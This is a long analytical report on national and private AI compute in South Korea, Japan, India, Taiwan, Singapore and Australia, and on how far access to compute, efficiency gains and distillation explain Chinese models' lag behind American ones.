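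Grok 4 took over 200 times as much compute to train as any of the Japanese or Korean models. The Korean teams trained their models more than a year after the Japanese teams and used mixture-of-experts designs, which let them train on four to ten times as many tokens with about the same compute.

Both Korean developers report good results in Korean. SK Telecom's model matches or beats strong open models in mathematics and Korean. On Upstage's test of Korean office work, Solar Open 2 scored 86.8, compared with 3.4 for its predecessor. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) puts this score about level with that of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which is more than six times as large. Developers choose which tests to report, so the independent index is better evidence of general ability. Upstage was ten points behind Motif on that index.

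### From many teams to one large project

South Korea's government has concluded that the competition can't produce a frontier model. It plans to invest 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) in a separate frontier project starting in March 2027, possibly through a new company that the leading developers would join. Nam (2026), in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*, reports that 3.9 trillion won would pay for 10,000 Vera Rubin GPUs and the rest for training data. Companies would have to match the government's money. The goal is to compete with the leading Chinese open models.

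The 10,000 GPUs would equal about 88,000 H100e, or 6% of Colossus 2. At 40% utilisation and 8-bit precision, they could complete a 10^26 FLOP training run, about 60 times the size of A.X K2's, in 17 days. That would be a large advance for South Korea, but the project would have far fewer chips than the leading developers for experiments and serving users.

The old competition will continue, with two finalists due in February 2027. Each was promised 1,000 GPUs for that year and may join the frontier project instead. Bae argues that industry also needs cheaper, specialised models. But *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) reports that Lee Seong-yeob, a professor at Korea University, expects companies and public bodies to choose the frontier model if it succeeds, and doubts that the older project would then be worth continuing. Funding for the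 frontier project is part of a 2027 budget that includes 21.3 trillion won ($16 billion) for AI and semiconductors. *South Korea to double spending on AI and chips in 2027* (The Straits Times) reports that the budget still needed Parliament's approval when President Lee Jae Myung presented it on 2 November.

### Research, industry or independence?

Both governments are buying research capacity. ABCI 3.0 and HANGANG are big enough for scientific models and for training researchers, and they cost little compared with commercial clusters. HANGANG cost less than a tenth of what South Korea wants to spend on GPUs for its frontier project.

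Japan's cloud subsidies mainly build industrial capability. They give Japanese companies experience running large clusters and customers a domestic alternative to Amazon or Microsoft. In South Korea, private orders build much of this capability. Samsung plans to use its GPUs for chip manufacturing and Hyundai for cars and robots, so most of the 260,000 GPUs won't be available to developers of language models.

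South Korea puts more weight on independence than Japan does. It removed Naver's team in a dispute over foreign technology, while Japan paid ABEJA to improve a French model. Owning the clusters and the models gives a government some protection, because a foreign company can't withdraw a model that already runs on domestic machines.

Both countries still depend on Nvidia, whose GPUs are used in every large cluster described above. Japan will depend on them more with FugakuNEXT than it did with Fugaku. South Korea plans a test area for its own AI chips at Haenam, but those chips are unproven in large training runs. South Korea's memory industry may be its strongest protection, since Nvidia needs high-bandwidth memory from Samsung and SK Hynix about as much as South Korea needs Nvidia's GPUs.

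## What are India, Taiwan, Singapore and Australia building?

None of these four countries has a public machine big enough to train a frontier model. India's government subsidises access to more than 45,000 GPUs, but they belong to over a dozen companies. Taiwan, Singapore and Australia have small national supercomputers. The largest clusters in all four countries are private, and many are still under construction or only planned.

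### India's subsidised pool

India approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024, with a budget of 103.7 billion rupees (about $1.2 billion) over five years. Of that, 45.6 billion rupees is for compute, according to Financial Express' *Inside India’s Rs 10,372 crore AI push to reduce Silicon Valley reliance*. Companies bid to supply GPUs, and the lowest bid sets the hourly price for each type of chip. The government pays part of the bill for approved users instead of buying the GPUs itself.

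*Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (Business Standard, 2026) reports that India's GPU pool has 14 suppliers, including Jio Platforms, Tata Communications and Yotta. In the first round, ten companies offered 18,693 GPUs, 77% of them Nvidia H100s or H200s. The pool had grown to 38,231 GPUs by March 2026 (IANS, 2026) and to more than 45,000 by June. An official told Hindustan Times that it should reach 100,000 by the end of 2026 (*Parl panel flags delays and underutilisation of funds in AI, chip schemes*). That looks unlikely, since the latest tender is for only 10,000.

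After three rounds of bidding, the average price was about 115 rupees per GPU-hour, and an H100 cost about 140. The subsidy covers up to 40%, so an H100 can cost as little as 84 rupees an hour, or just under $1. The 65 rupees that officials often quote is roughly the average price after the full subsidy.

Users apply through an online portal with a short proposal. The Centre for Society and Policy (2026), a research group at the Indian Institute of Science, describes two routes. Requests for up to 50 GPUs and 5,000 GPU-hours without a subsidy need little review. Established researchers get the GPUs automatically if they are available, while students and start-ups need an endorsement. A committee judges larger requests, and all requests for a subsidy, on clarity, national importance, social benefit and the team's experience. Of the 190 projects approved by March 2026, 78 came from government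 bodies, 76 from start-ups and other small companies, and 27 from academics.

### How many of India's GPUs are in use?

India's official figures for subsidised GPU time conflict. By November 2025 the government had allocated 22,754 GPUs and committed 4.4 billion rupees in subsidies. If subsidies cover 40% of the average price, that would support about 95 million GPU-hours. But ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026) reports that in August 2026 a minister told Parliament the total approved so far was 9.3 million hours (93.18 lakh). The government programme's whole GPU pool could supply that in about ten days.

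The figure given to Parliament is probably ten times too low, perhaps because someone wrote "lakh" (100,000) instead of "million". A total of 93 million hours over the 17 months since the portal opened would equal about 7,500 GPUs running continuously, or a fifth of a pool of 38,000. This fits an estimate by the research firm Rhodium Group, quoted by Financial Express, that nearly 80% of the GPUs are unused.

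Rhodium attributes the weak demand to how Indian companies use AI. The big IT firms mostly deploy other companies' models and prefer global clouds. Few start-ups train their own models, and Indian AI start-ups raised only $1.3 billion in 2025. Price is therefore unlikely to be the main obstacle.

The government has responded by letting suppliers sell their spare capacity abroad at commercial rates. In the new tender, it also plans to buy five years of GPU time in advance and allocate it as users apply. This moves the risk of idle chips from the suppliers to the state. Buying all the hours of 10,000 GPUs for five years at 115 rupees per GPU-hour would cost about 50 billion rupees, more than the mission's whole compute budget. The government will need more money, lower bids or fewer hours.

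The mission spent only 2.6 billion rupees in the first nine months of the 2025–26 financial year, out of an original allocation of 20 billion. The ministry told a parliamentary committee that the mission was still at an early stage.

India is also buying a system of about 1.1 exaflop/s for a government data centre in Delhi. If that figure is its 16-bit speed, the system will be about as fast as 1,100 H100s.

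### Models from the Indian pool

The mission supports 20 model projects, and the developers keep the intellectual property. The best-known developer is Sarvam AI, a Bengaluru start-up. In 2025 the government allotted it 4,096 H100s for six months, about a tenth of the pool. *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B* describes two mixture-of-experts models trained from scratch on these chips. Socket AI, also in Bengaluru, released a third large model, EKA-1, in November 2026.

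| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarvam 30B | 30 billion | 2.4 billion | 16 trillion | 2.3 × 10^23 |
| Sarvam 105B | 105 billion | about 10 billion | 12 trillion | 7.2 × 10^23 |
| EKA-1 | 26 billion | not given | 7.5 trillion | at most 1.2 × 10^24 |

At 40% utilisation, 4,096 H100s could finish the main training of Sarvam 105B in about five days. Sarvam had far more compute than that run needed, leaving plenty for experiments, reinforcement learning and producing training data.

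Sarvam reports that its larger model, Sarvam 105B, wins about 90% of comparisons in Indian languages, with Google's Gemini 3 as the judge. The model does less well on general ability. Artificial Analysis' *Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B* (2026) gave the model 18 points on its index in April, while the Korean models in the previous section scored between 31 and 47 in August. Sarvam 105B used about half as much training compute as those models, which may explain part of the gap, but the Korean models also came out later.

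Kanchwala's *Sarvam Bets Big On India's AI Future With Trillion-Parameter Model* reports that Sarvam now wants to train a model with more than a trillion parameters. The company is working with partners to bring newer training chips to India, and it serves users on GPUs it obtained without government help, according to Business Today's *Sarvam AI targets global inference players with Token Factory*. Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam* reports that the government plans to take a 1–2% stake in Sarvam in return for its support. The stake would be worth $15–30 million at the company's latest valuation.

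### Jamnagar and Visakhapatnam

Private companies are planning much larger projects. The conglomerate Reliance expects to open the first 120 megawatts of an AI campus at Jamnagar, on India's west coast, by the end of 2026. Business Standard's *Reliance Intelligence bets big on AI with Jamnagar compute platform* reports that Reliance will start with Nvidia GB300s equivalent to 75,000 H100s and grow to more than 200,000.

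Reliance calculates these equivalents from inference performance, where the newer chips have a bigger advantage. At the density of Malaysia's Nusajaya campus, 120 megawatts would hold about 150,000 H100e by the 8-bit measure, still several times the government's pool. Financial Express' *Ambani lays out sovereign AI, satellite playbook* describes Reliance as more interested in hosting and selling AI services than in building frontier models.

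Meta will lease another building at Jamnagar. Reliance is to deliver 168 megawatts by mid-2028, which Meta will use for its worldwide operations, according to Telegraph India's *Mukesh Ambani's Reliance, Meta join hands for AI data centre*. Google is building an AI hub at Visakhapatnam, on the east coast, as part of a $15 billion investment it announced in 2025.

Little of this was running by autumn 2026. Mint's *The great compute buildout* reports that Microsoft opened a large data centre in Hyderabad in August, while Google's hub was still under construction. India had about 1.8 gigawatts of operating data centre capacity of all kinds. Estimates of how much companies have promised to invest range from over $100 billion in Mint to over $300 billion in Rhodium Group's *Hyperscaler Heaven?*.

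Rhodium Group expects these sites to serve mainly foreign cloud companies. Hyperscalers already lease roughly 60% of India's data-centre capacity, while sites used only by Indian organisations make up less than 13%. India encourages this by offering a tax holiday until 2047 to foreign cloud companies that serve customers abroad from Indian data centres. Rhodium also warns that state governments may cut their own incentives once it becomes clear that the sites create few jobs.

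### Taiwan

Taiwan's fastest public machine is NANO 4, at the National Center for High-performance Computing. It ranked 29th in the world in November 2025, with an HPL score of 81.6 petaflop/s. Its theoretical peak of 117.9 petaflop/s exactly matches that of 1,760 H200s. NANO 4 also has two racks of Nvidia's newer GB200s, which bring its total to about 2,100 H100e, a third of Japan's ABCI 3.0 and a quarter of South Korea's HANGANG.

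Researchers and companies can apply for time on the centre's machines. The government has also used public compute for TAIDE, a family of language models for Taiwan's variety of written Chinese. The TAIDE team adapted Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, which took far less compute than training from scratch.

Taiwan's largest private project is a cluster that Nvidia and the electronics manufacturer Foxconn announced with the government in May 2025. They planned to install 10,000 Blackwell GPUs, and TSMC's researchers were to be among the users. In November 2025 Foxconn described a 27-megawatt, $1.4 billion site with GB300s, due in the first half of 2026. Ten thousand GB300s would equal about 25,000 H100e, which is twelve times the capacity of NANO 4 but less than 2% of Colossus 2's. Nvidia also owns Taipei-1, a smaller machine in the southern city of Kaohsiung, and lets Taiwanese researchers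 and companies use part of it.

These numbers are small for an island that makes nearly all the world's leading AI chips. The main reason is that TSMC makes chips to order and never owns them. Nvidia, Google and Amazon design the chips and pay TSMC to make them, and the finished products go to the highest bidders. Taiwan would have to pay the same prices as everyone else, and no Taiwanese company spends as much on AI data centres as the American hyperscalers do. Local demand is also modest, because Taiwan has no large cloud company or frontier developer.

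Taiwan's limited electricity supply makes it harder to attract foreign clusters. The island imports over 95% of its energy and closed its last nuclear reactor in May 2025. In 2024, the state utility stopped approving data centres above 5 megawatts in the north. Chip factories need the same power, and TSMC alone uses roughly 8–9% of the island's electricity. Taiwan probably earns more from a megawatt used in a chip factory than it would from one used in a data centre, which could just as easily be built in Johor.

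Chip-making gives Taiwan influence. Nvidia depends on TSMC and on Taiwanese server makers, which helps explain why it puts clusters and research in Taiwan. But that influence has brought Taiwan the equivalent of tens of thousands of H100s at most, while the United States has about 70% of the world's compute even though it makes few of the chips.

### Singapore

The National Supercomputing Centre Singapore runs ASPIRE 2A+, which has 320 H100s. In 2024 the government promised S$270 million (about $200 million) for the centre's next machines. It also set aside up to S$500 million to secure AI compute for researchers and companies. Another programme, worth up to S$150 million, helps local businesses pay for AI tools and computing from the big cloud companies. Paying for access makes sense for Singapore because it has little room for large clusters and had paused new data centres once before.

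Singapore's best-known models are SEA-LION, a family for Southeast Asian languages such as Indonesian, Thai and Vietnamese. They are part of a S$70 million national programme that began in December 2023. AI Singapore, a research programme, trained the first 7-billion-parameter model from scratch on 980 billion tokens, which took about 4 × 10^22 FLOP. It used 256 older Nvidia A100s rented from Amazon for 22 days.

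AI Singapore then stopped training models from scratch. Later versions start from Llama, Gemma or Alibaba's Qwen and are trained further on text in the region's languages. This was sensible because the newer models have abilities that took their original developers far more compute to produce than Singapore had. But it makes Singapore dependent on American and Chinese companies continuing to release open models.

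Singapore's national supercomputer, ASPIRE 2A+, has been more useful for smaller projects. The government research agency A*STAR used 128 of the machine's H100s to train MERaLiON, a model that understands speech in Singapore's mix of accents and languages, in about two days. MERaLiON also combined existing models, including SEA-LION.

### Australia

Australia's leading research machine is Setonix, at the Pawsey centre in Perth. Astronomers use it to process radio telescope data, and other scientists use it for work such as climate and chemistry simulations. It scores 27 petaflop/s on HPL, about the same per chip as a machine built from H100s would. But its 768 AMD MI250X accelerators are much slower than H100s at the low-precision arithmetic used in AI. They match about 300 H100s at 16-bit precision and only about 150 at 8-bit, because the MI250X runs no faster at 8 bits than at 16.

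Firmus, an Australian company, plans to install 18,400 Nvidia GB300s in Melbourne as part of its Southgate project. At 2.5 H100e each, they would total about 46,000 H100e, 300 times Setonix's capacity by the same measure. Firmus hopes to reach 1.6 gigawatts across several sites by 2028.

Australians disagree about whether the government should pay for AI compute. The Australian Academy of Science has called for a long-term national plan, because research machines age quickly and funding for replacements is irregular. Supporters of "sovereign AI" also argue that Australia shouldn't rely on foreign models for public services. One start-up, Sovereign Australia AI, ordered 256 Nvidia B200s in 2025 to train its own models. Measured in H100e, those chips have almost four times the capacity of Setonix.

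Australia's National AI Plan of December 2025 relies mainly on private investment. Amazon has promised A$20 billion for Australian data centres by 2029, and OpenAI has agreed to work with the local operator NextDC on a A$7 billion campus in Sydney. This approach saves public money, and most companies can rent the computing power they need. Private investment does less for researchers, who often can't pay commercial prices and may need a machine for years.

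### Who can train what?

The table shows how long each cluster would take to train a model like Sarvam 105B and to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP, assuming 16-bit numbers, 40% utilisation and exclusive use of every chip.

| Cluster | Approximate H100s at 16 bits | Sarvam 105B | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setonix | 300 | 10 weeks | 27 years |
| ASPIRE 2A+ | 320 | 9 weeks | 25 years |
| NANO 4 | 2,100 | 10 days | 4 years |
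| Sarvam's share of the Indian pool | 4,096 | 5 days | 2 years |
| Foxconn and Nvidia, planned | 25,000 | 20 hours | 4 months |
| Southgate Melbourne, planned | 46,000 | 11 hours | 2 months |
| Jamnagar, first 120 MW | 150,000 | 3 hours | 3 weeks |

A national machine mostly helps scientists and students, who can use it to train specialised models and adapt open ones. Hundreds of projects share the machine, so no project gets all of it for ten weeks. A national machine is the best of the three approaches for work with no commercial value.

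A subsidised pool also reaches start-ups, and a favoured developer can use it to train a respectable model from scratch. The government can divide the chips among many users or concentrate them on a few. In Singh's *India's AI compute race*, Hari Balaji of the consultancy EY argues for giving them to a few developers, because scale matters so much for frontier models. Omprakash Subbarao, who runs a research company at the Indian Institute of Science, would guarantee researchers a basic allocation and give start-ups more as they show results. With most of the pool idle, India could do both. But even 20,000 spare GPUs would be of limited use to one developer if they were spread across ten companies' data centres.

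In these four countries, only private clusters are large enough for frontier training. Foreign companies that build or rent them decide what runs on the chips. Meta could train a frontier model in Jamnagar, but local start-ups would get no special access, just as they get none in Johor. A domestic owner such as Reliance or Firmus could favour local developers, but it needs to rent out its capacity, and the customers who can pay for tens of thousands of chips are mostly American or Chinese.

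## Does access to compute decide who can train large models?

Compute largely decides who trains the most capable models first. It has much less influence on who can train a good model a year later. The table shows how long four sites would need for a run of 10^26 FLOP, the size of the earlier worked example, and for one the size of Grok 4's, which was five times as large:

| Site | H100e | 10^26 FLOP | 5 × 10^26 FLOP | Time per training step |
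|---|---|---|---|---|
| HANGANG, South Korea | 8,496 | 11 months | 4.7 years | 56 seconds |
| Huawei Horinger, China | 81,000 | 36 days | 6 months | 6 seconds |
| DayOne Nusajaya, Malaysia | 584,000 | 5 days | 25 days | 0.8 seconds |
| Colossus 2, United States | 1,112,000 | 2.6 days | 13 days | 0.4 seconds |

HANGANG's size is the GPU count reported in The Korea Times, and the other sizes are Epoch AI's estimates. The Colossus 2 estimate dates from August 2026, before the site's latest expansion. The training times assume 16-bit numbers, 40% utilisation and no failures. That utilisation is probably too high for Huawei's chips. Tech Buzz China uses 30%, which Huawei reported for a well-tuned run on about 6,000 Ascends. Horinger would need 48 days at 30% utilisation.

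The most important assumption in the table is that every chip at a site works on the same run. But Horinger's AI buildings stand in two separate zones, the chips at Nusajaya may belong to several customers, and Epoch AI lists three companies as users of Colossus 2. Hundreds of research projects will share HANGANG.

Even a site with one user and a perfect network would struggle to reach the shortest times. The last column assumes a model with 500 billion active parameters and a batch of 63 million tokens per step, the largest DeepSeek used for V3. At that batch size, Colossus 2 would have to complete more than two steps a second, with about 440,000 chips exchanging gradients at each step. Meta's steps on 100,000 GPUs took about 20 seconds each. Larger batches would reduce the number of steps needed, but only up to a point.

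On paper, at least two sites in Asia could train a 10^26 FLOP model within two months. But very few developers in the region can get a whole site to themselves. They also need compute for more than the final training run, which Tech Buzz China estimates may take a fifth or less of the compute a developer spends on a model.

### Which countries train large models?

Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* adds up the training compute of the models in Epoch AI's database by year and country. By August 2026, the United States and China accounted for nearly all of it. The sum includes only models with a compute estimate, and it probably understates the American share because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer publish the sizes of their models.

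Counting models instead of compute makes the field look less concentrated. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025*, which uses the same database, counted 40 notable models from the United States in 2024, 15 from China and three from Europe. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* counts every model trained with more than 10^23 FLOP, which costs hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. All the Korean models described earlier are above that threshold, as are both of Sarvam's and the two largest Japanese ones. But training a model with 10^23 FLOP takes a thousandth of the compute in the first column of the table above, so more countries can join the list without getting closer to the frontier.

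These figures fit the view that access to compute determines who can train large models, but they can't prove it, because the two countries with the most compute also have the most AI researchers and the most investment.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

China is the best test case, because it has plenty of researchers and engineers but only about 10% of the world's AI compute. Since 2023, American developers have made every model that led the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months, and by seven on average. In 2026, CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, estimated that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind. CAISI used nine benchmarks, including two whose questions DeepSeek could not have trained on.

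The gap seemed to have nearly closed in July 2026, when Moonshot released Kimi K3. On Arena, a site where users compare models' answers, K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at designing web pages and other user interfaces, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that many observers, including Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, had not expected a Chinese model this good for another six months.

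K3 did much worse on hacking tests by the British and American government institutes. In a simulated attack on a company network, it completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) also describes 41 tasks based on flaws in browser software. K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best models did in about 20 of the tasks. Imitating a better model's style helps less on these tests, so they are probably a better guide to the gap than users' votes.

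Bloomberg Intelligence published the smallest estimate of the gap, 3%, in October. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 on a test called LiveBench and Anthropic's model scored 83.4. This difference in points on one test can't be converted into months. When the leading models all score above 80, models with similar scores can also differ widely on harder problems.

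By late November the gap had widened again. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. Part of the difference comes from tests Artificial Analysis had recently added, on which Chinese models do slightly worse. For 2026 as a whole, the lag is best summarized as six to eight months.

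### What Chinese developers say

Chinese developers often say that limited access to chips holds them back. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. In January 2026 Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the American leaders within three to five years at less than 20%. He said that serving customers used up most of Alibaba's compute, while OpenAI could devote huge amounts to research. MLex (2026) reports that a month later Moonshot said it faced an acute shortage of computing resources and publicly asked for more suppliers.

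The shortage has been most visible when companies run their models for users. In 2025, Moonshot apologised for the slowness of Kimi K2, according to Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them*. A year later, users still found K3 noticeably slower than leading American models (TrendForce).

Moonshot may soon provide a more direct test. It rents its training compute, mainly abroad, and new American rules require a licence for large rentals to Chinese companies. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* cites a person familiar with Moonshot's operations as saying that losing all overseas compute would lengthen the time between major releases from six months to a year or more. Capacity in China could not make up the shortfall. In that case, Kimi K4 might arrive around the middle of 2027.

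If Moonshot released models 12 months apart, and each was as close to the frontier at release as before, its average lag would grow by about three months and its lag just before each release by six. But the 12-month interval is one unnamed person's forecast for a complete cut-off. Moonshot is already looking for compute in Europe and plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about using their processors for training.

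Some Chinese developers are less exposed than others to US curbs on overseas computing. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge told VOA, in *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on foreign data centres, while others combine Nvidia and domestic chips. He expects it to become clear in 2027 whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs at close to the performance that leading Western developers achieve.

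Meituan's LongCat 2.0 suggests that Chinese chips can sustain fairly large training runs. Meituan, a food-delivery company, says it trained the model on 50,000 of them. LongCat has 1.6 trillion parameters, about 48 billion of them active, and Meituan trained it on 35 trillion tokens, which took about 10^25 FLOP. Tech Buzz China infers from the chips' small memory that they were similar to the Ascend 910B, and estimates that the run took 33 days. LongCat performs about as well as Google's small Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, so the run is good evidence that China can train large models on its own chips, but not that it can train leading ones.

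### How Chinese models get so close with less compute

The lag is much shorter than the difference in compute would suggest. Frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year, so a developer seven months behind should be using about 2.6 times less. Kimi K3 used far less than that. It activates 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters for each token. Moonshot has not said how many tokens it used, but with the same 35 trillion as LongCat:

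6 × 104 × 10^9 × 35 × 10^12 ≈ 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP

K3's estimated training compute is less than a twentieth of Grok 4's, yet K3 is almost certainly the better model. Grok 4 was a year older, and its total includes reinforcement learning, which the estimate for K3 leaves out. Even so, something other than compute must explain most of the difference.

According to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, each further step in capability takes several times as much compute as the last, so even a large difference in chips sets a developer back only a few months. A developer's progress also depends on better methods and on learning from the leaders.

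### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million paid for

The best-known argument against the importance of compute is that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a competitive model cheaply. In December 2024 it reported that training its V3 model had taken 2.8 million GPU-hours on Nvidia H800s, or $5.6 million at an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour. V3 performed about as well as Meta's Llama 3.1, which had used about 11 times as much training compute. When DeepSeek's next model, R1, became popular in January 2025, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of market value in a day.

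DeepSeek's reported $5.6 million is a believable price for V3's final training run. At the usual estimate of 6 FLOP per active parameter per token, training V3's 37 billion active parameters on 14.8 trillion tokens required 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which 2,048 H800s could complete in about two months. But DeepSeek's report says the figure excludes earlier research and experiments. It also excludes salaries and the cost of buying the chips. The $294,000 cost of R1 covers only the further training of V3.

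DeepSeek's total resources were much larger. Swanson and Tobin write in *Did US tech control failure spur China’s AI leap?* that it had at least 10,000 Nvidia A100s by 2021, before the export controls. SemiAnalysis estimated in early 2025 that the company had access to about 50,000 chips of the H100's generation and had spent $1.6 billion on servers. DeepSeek has not confirmed this estimate. If it is right, the final run cost less than half a per cent of what DeepSeek spent on servers.

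Amodei argued at the time that V3 was roughly in line with the normal fall in training costs, which Anthropic puts at about fourfold a year. He competes with DeepSeek and supports export controls, so the argument serves his interests, but it is still persuasive because the American models that V3 matched were seven to ten months old. DeepSeek showed that a skilled team with a few thousand chips could nearly catch up. But it depended on chips bought before the United States banned exports of the H800 to China, and it later failed to train R2 on Huawei chips.

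### Does better efficiency help followers catch up?

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho and colleagues compared over 200 evaluations of models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months.

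At that rate, in three years a developer could match the result of today's 10^26 FLOP run with about 4.4 × 10^24 FLOP. HANGANG could complete the smaller run in 15 days, compared with 11 months for today's. A given level of ability therefore soon comes within reach of national supercomputers and small companies.

The leading developers can use the same efficiency methods, however, and they keep buying chips. If their training compute grew fivefold a year, it would be 125 times larger after three years, in addition to the same gain in efficiency. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) argues that efficiency gains let more developers reach any given ability, but that the best-equipped ones usually reach it first and then move beyond it.

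Large developers may gain more from better algorithms than small ones do. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues tested individual improvements and found that most of the gain since 2012 came from changes that help more at larger scale. The most important was the switch to the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. Small models improved much more slowly. Finding new methods also takes compute, because researchers have to test them.

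Scarce compute probably pushes Chinese developers to look harder for ways to use less of it. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, planned to release a flagship model with roughly 3 trillion parameters in November 2026 but fell behind schedule. It instead released GLM-5.4, which is built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters, and says a new design lets it match models three or four times as large. Z.ai still intends to train the larger model, so it evidently doesn't see efficiency as a replacement for compute.

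### Distillation

In distillation, a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one. This saves much of the work of finding good solutions to hard problems, because the stronger model's developer has already done it. The Business Times reports that Anthropic linked nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models to suspected distillation by Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. The White House accused Moonshot of using Anthropic's Fable to create K3, according to Semafor's *US says China’s Moonshot stole from Anthropic*. Moonshot attributes K3's performance to its own design.

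Distillation can replace only a small part of training. If each of the 200 million exchanges contained 5,000 tokens, a generous guess, they would total a trillion tokens, or 3% of the text Meituan used for one model. A developer must also train a capable base model before it can make much use of the answers. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that blocking distillation mostly slows updates to existing models, while a lack of compute slows the large training runs needed for new flagship models.

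ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow them closely. Besides distilling American models, Chinese developers can copy methods that American companies have already proved, buy the same training tasks more cheaply, hire people who know how the leaders work, or steal secrets. ChinaTalk calls this "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding behind someone else. The estimate is rough, because nobody can observe how Chinese developers would do on their own.

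tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, count smuggled chips as help from the United States too. They single out distillation because it may matter a great deal and should be easier to stop than the other channels. American companies have begun to make it harder, and the effects are already showing. Safeguards have slowed both Z.ai and Moonshot, and Moonshot has turned to Google's and Meta's models instead. Distillation thus lowers the cost of staying close behind, but the benefit ends when the leader stops it, and copying answers is a poor way to get ahead.

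### Starting from an open model

A developer can avoid most of the cost of training by starting from a model whose weights are public, as AI Singapore and Japan's ABEJA did. Epoch AI finds that the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by only four months on average since January 2026. For most companies and governments, building on an open model is the cheapest way to get a strong model in their own language.

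Developers who adapt an open model still depend on someone with a large cluster to train the original, and that company may not release its next one. Alibaba, whose Qwen models are among the most popular starting points, kept the weights of its larger Qwen 4 private. Google had not released a new Gemma since April, according to Tom's Hardware. Chinese developers have had a particular reason to publish their weights because, as Mint's 2025 article explains, a company without enough chips to serve everyone can let foreign hosts run its models. If Chinese companies get more compute, they may have less reason to release their weights.

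The best open models also need a lot of hardware to run. Stored at 4 bits each, Kimi K3's weights alone take up 1,400 gigabytes, more than the combined memory of 16 H100s.

### Companies with plenty of compute and weaker models

Compute doesn't guarantee a good model. xAI built the first Colossus faster than expected, but it now rents more than half of its capacity to competitors, according to Measured AI's *xAI's Colossus Cluster*. Musk wrote in March 2026 that the company "was not built right first time around" and was being rebuilt. Measured AI takes the rentals as a sign that xAI's Grok models underperformed, reasoning that a developer that needed the machines for its own models would not lease them out. Meta's Llama 4 also disappointed users in 2025, despite the company's enormous stock of chips.

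Skill matters at a smaller scale too, as the very different scores in South Korea's model competition suggest.

xAI and Meta both benefited from having large amounts of compute, so neither is good evidence that a developer can do without it. xAI started in 2023, and its chips helped it catch up with much older companies within two years. It rented its spare chips to Anthropic. Meta had the resources to try again after a model failed, and by November 2026 its models ranked above every Chinese one. A developer that can pay for only one large run a year would not have that second chance.

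### Money and permission

As that deal shows, a developer can rent a cluster instead of owning one, but it needs enough money to sign long contracts and suppliers who are willing and allowed to sell it compute. Such contracts supply most of OpenAI's compute, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*.

At $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10^26 FLOP on H100s costs:

10^26 ÷ (989 × 10^12 × 0.4) ÷ 3,600 × $2 ≈ $140 million

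Z.ai's revenue in 2025 was $105 million, according to CAISI (2026). OpenAI earned about $13 billion that year, or the price of such a run every four days. Epoch AI finds that China's six leading AI firms together earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do. This gap can reinforce itself, because a developer with more revenue can rent more chips, train better models and serve more customers.

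Investors can make up for low revenue. Z.ai's market value rose from $7 billion in January 2026 to $65 billion in July, and Moonshot raised $3.5 billion in its latest round. At $2 an hour, $3.5 billion would rent 200,000 H100s for a year, more than twice the compute at Horinger. Moonshot's main problem is therefore getting permission to use advanced chips. The Business Times cites a report that it gave up a $150 million deal to use Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia.

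Developers in India, Japan and Australia, by contrast, can legally rent American chips at home or abroad, and few foreign suppliers would turn them away. But none of them has close to Moonshot's funding for training models. For them, permission is mainly a future risk, because the US government or a few cloud companies could restrict their access.

### Researchers and countries with little access

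University researchers have far less compute than any of these companies. Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed 50 academics at 35 institutions for *$100K or 100 Days* (2024). Two thirds rated their satisfaction with their computing power three out of five or lower, and only about a tenth had access to H100s. The sample is small, and people short of chips may have been more likely to answer.

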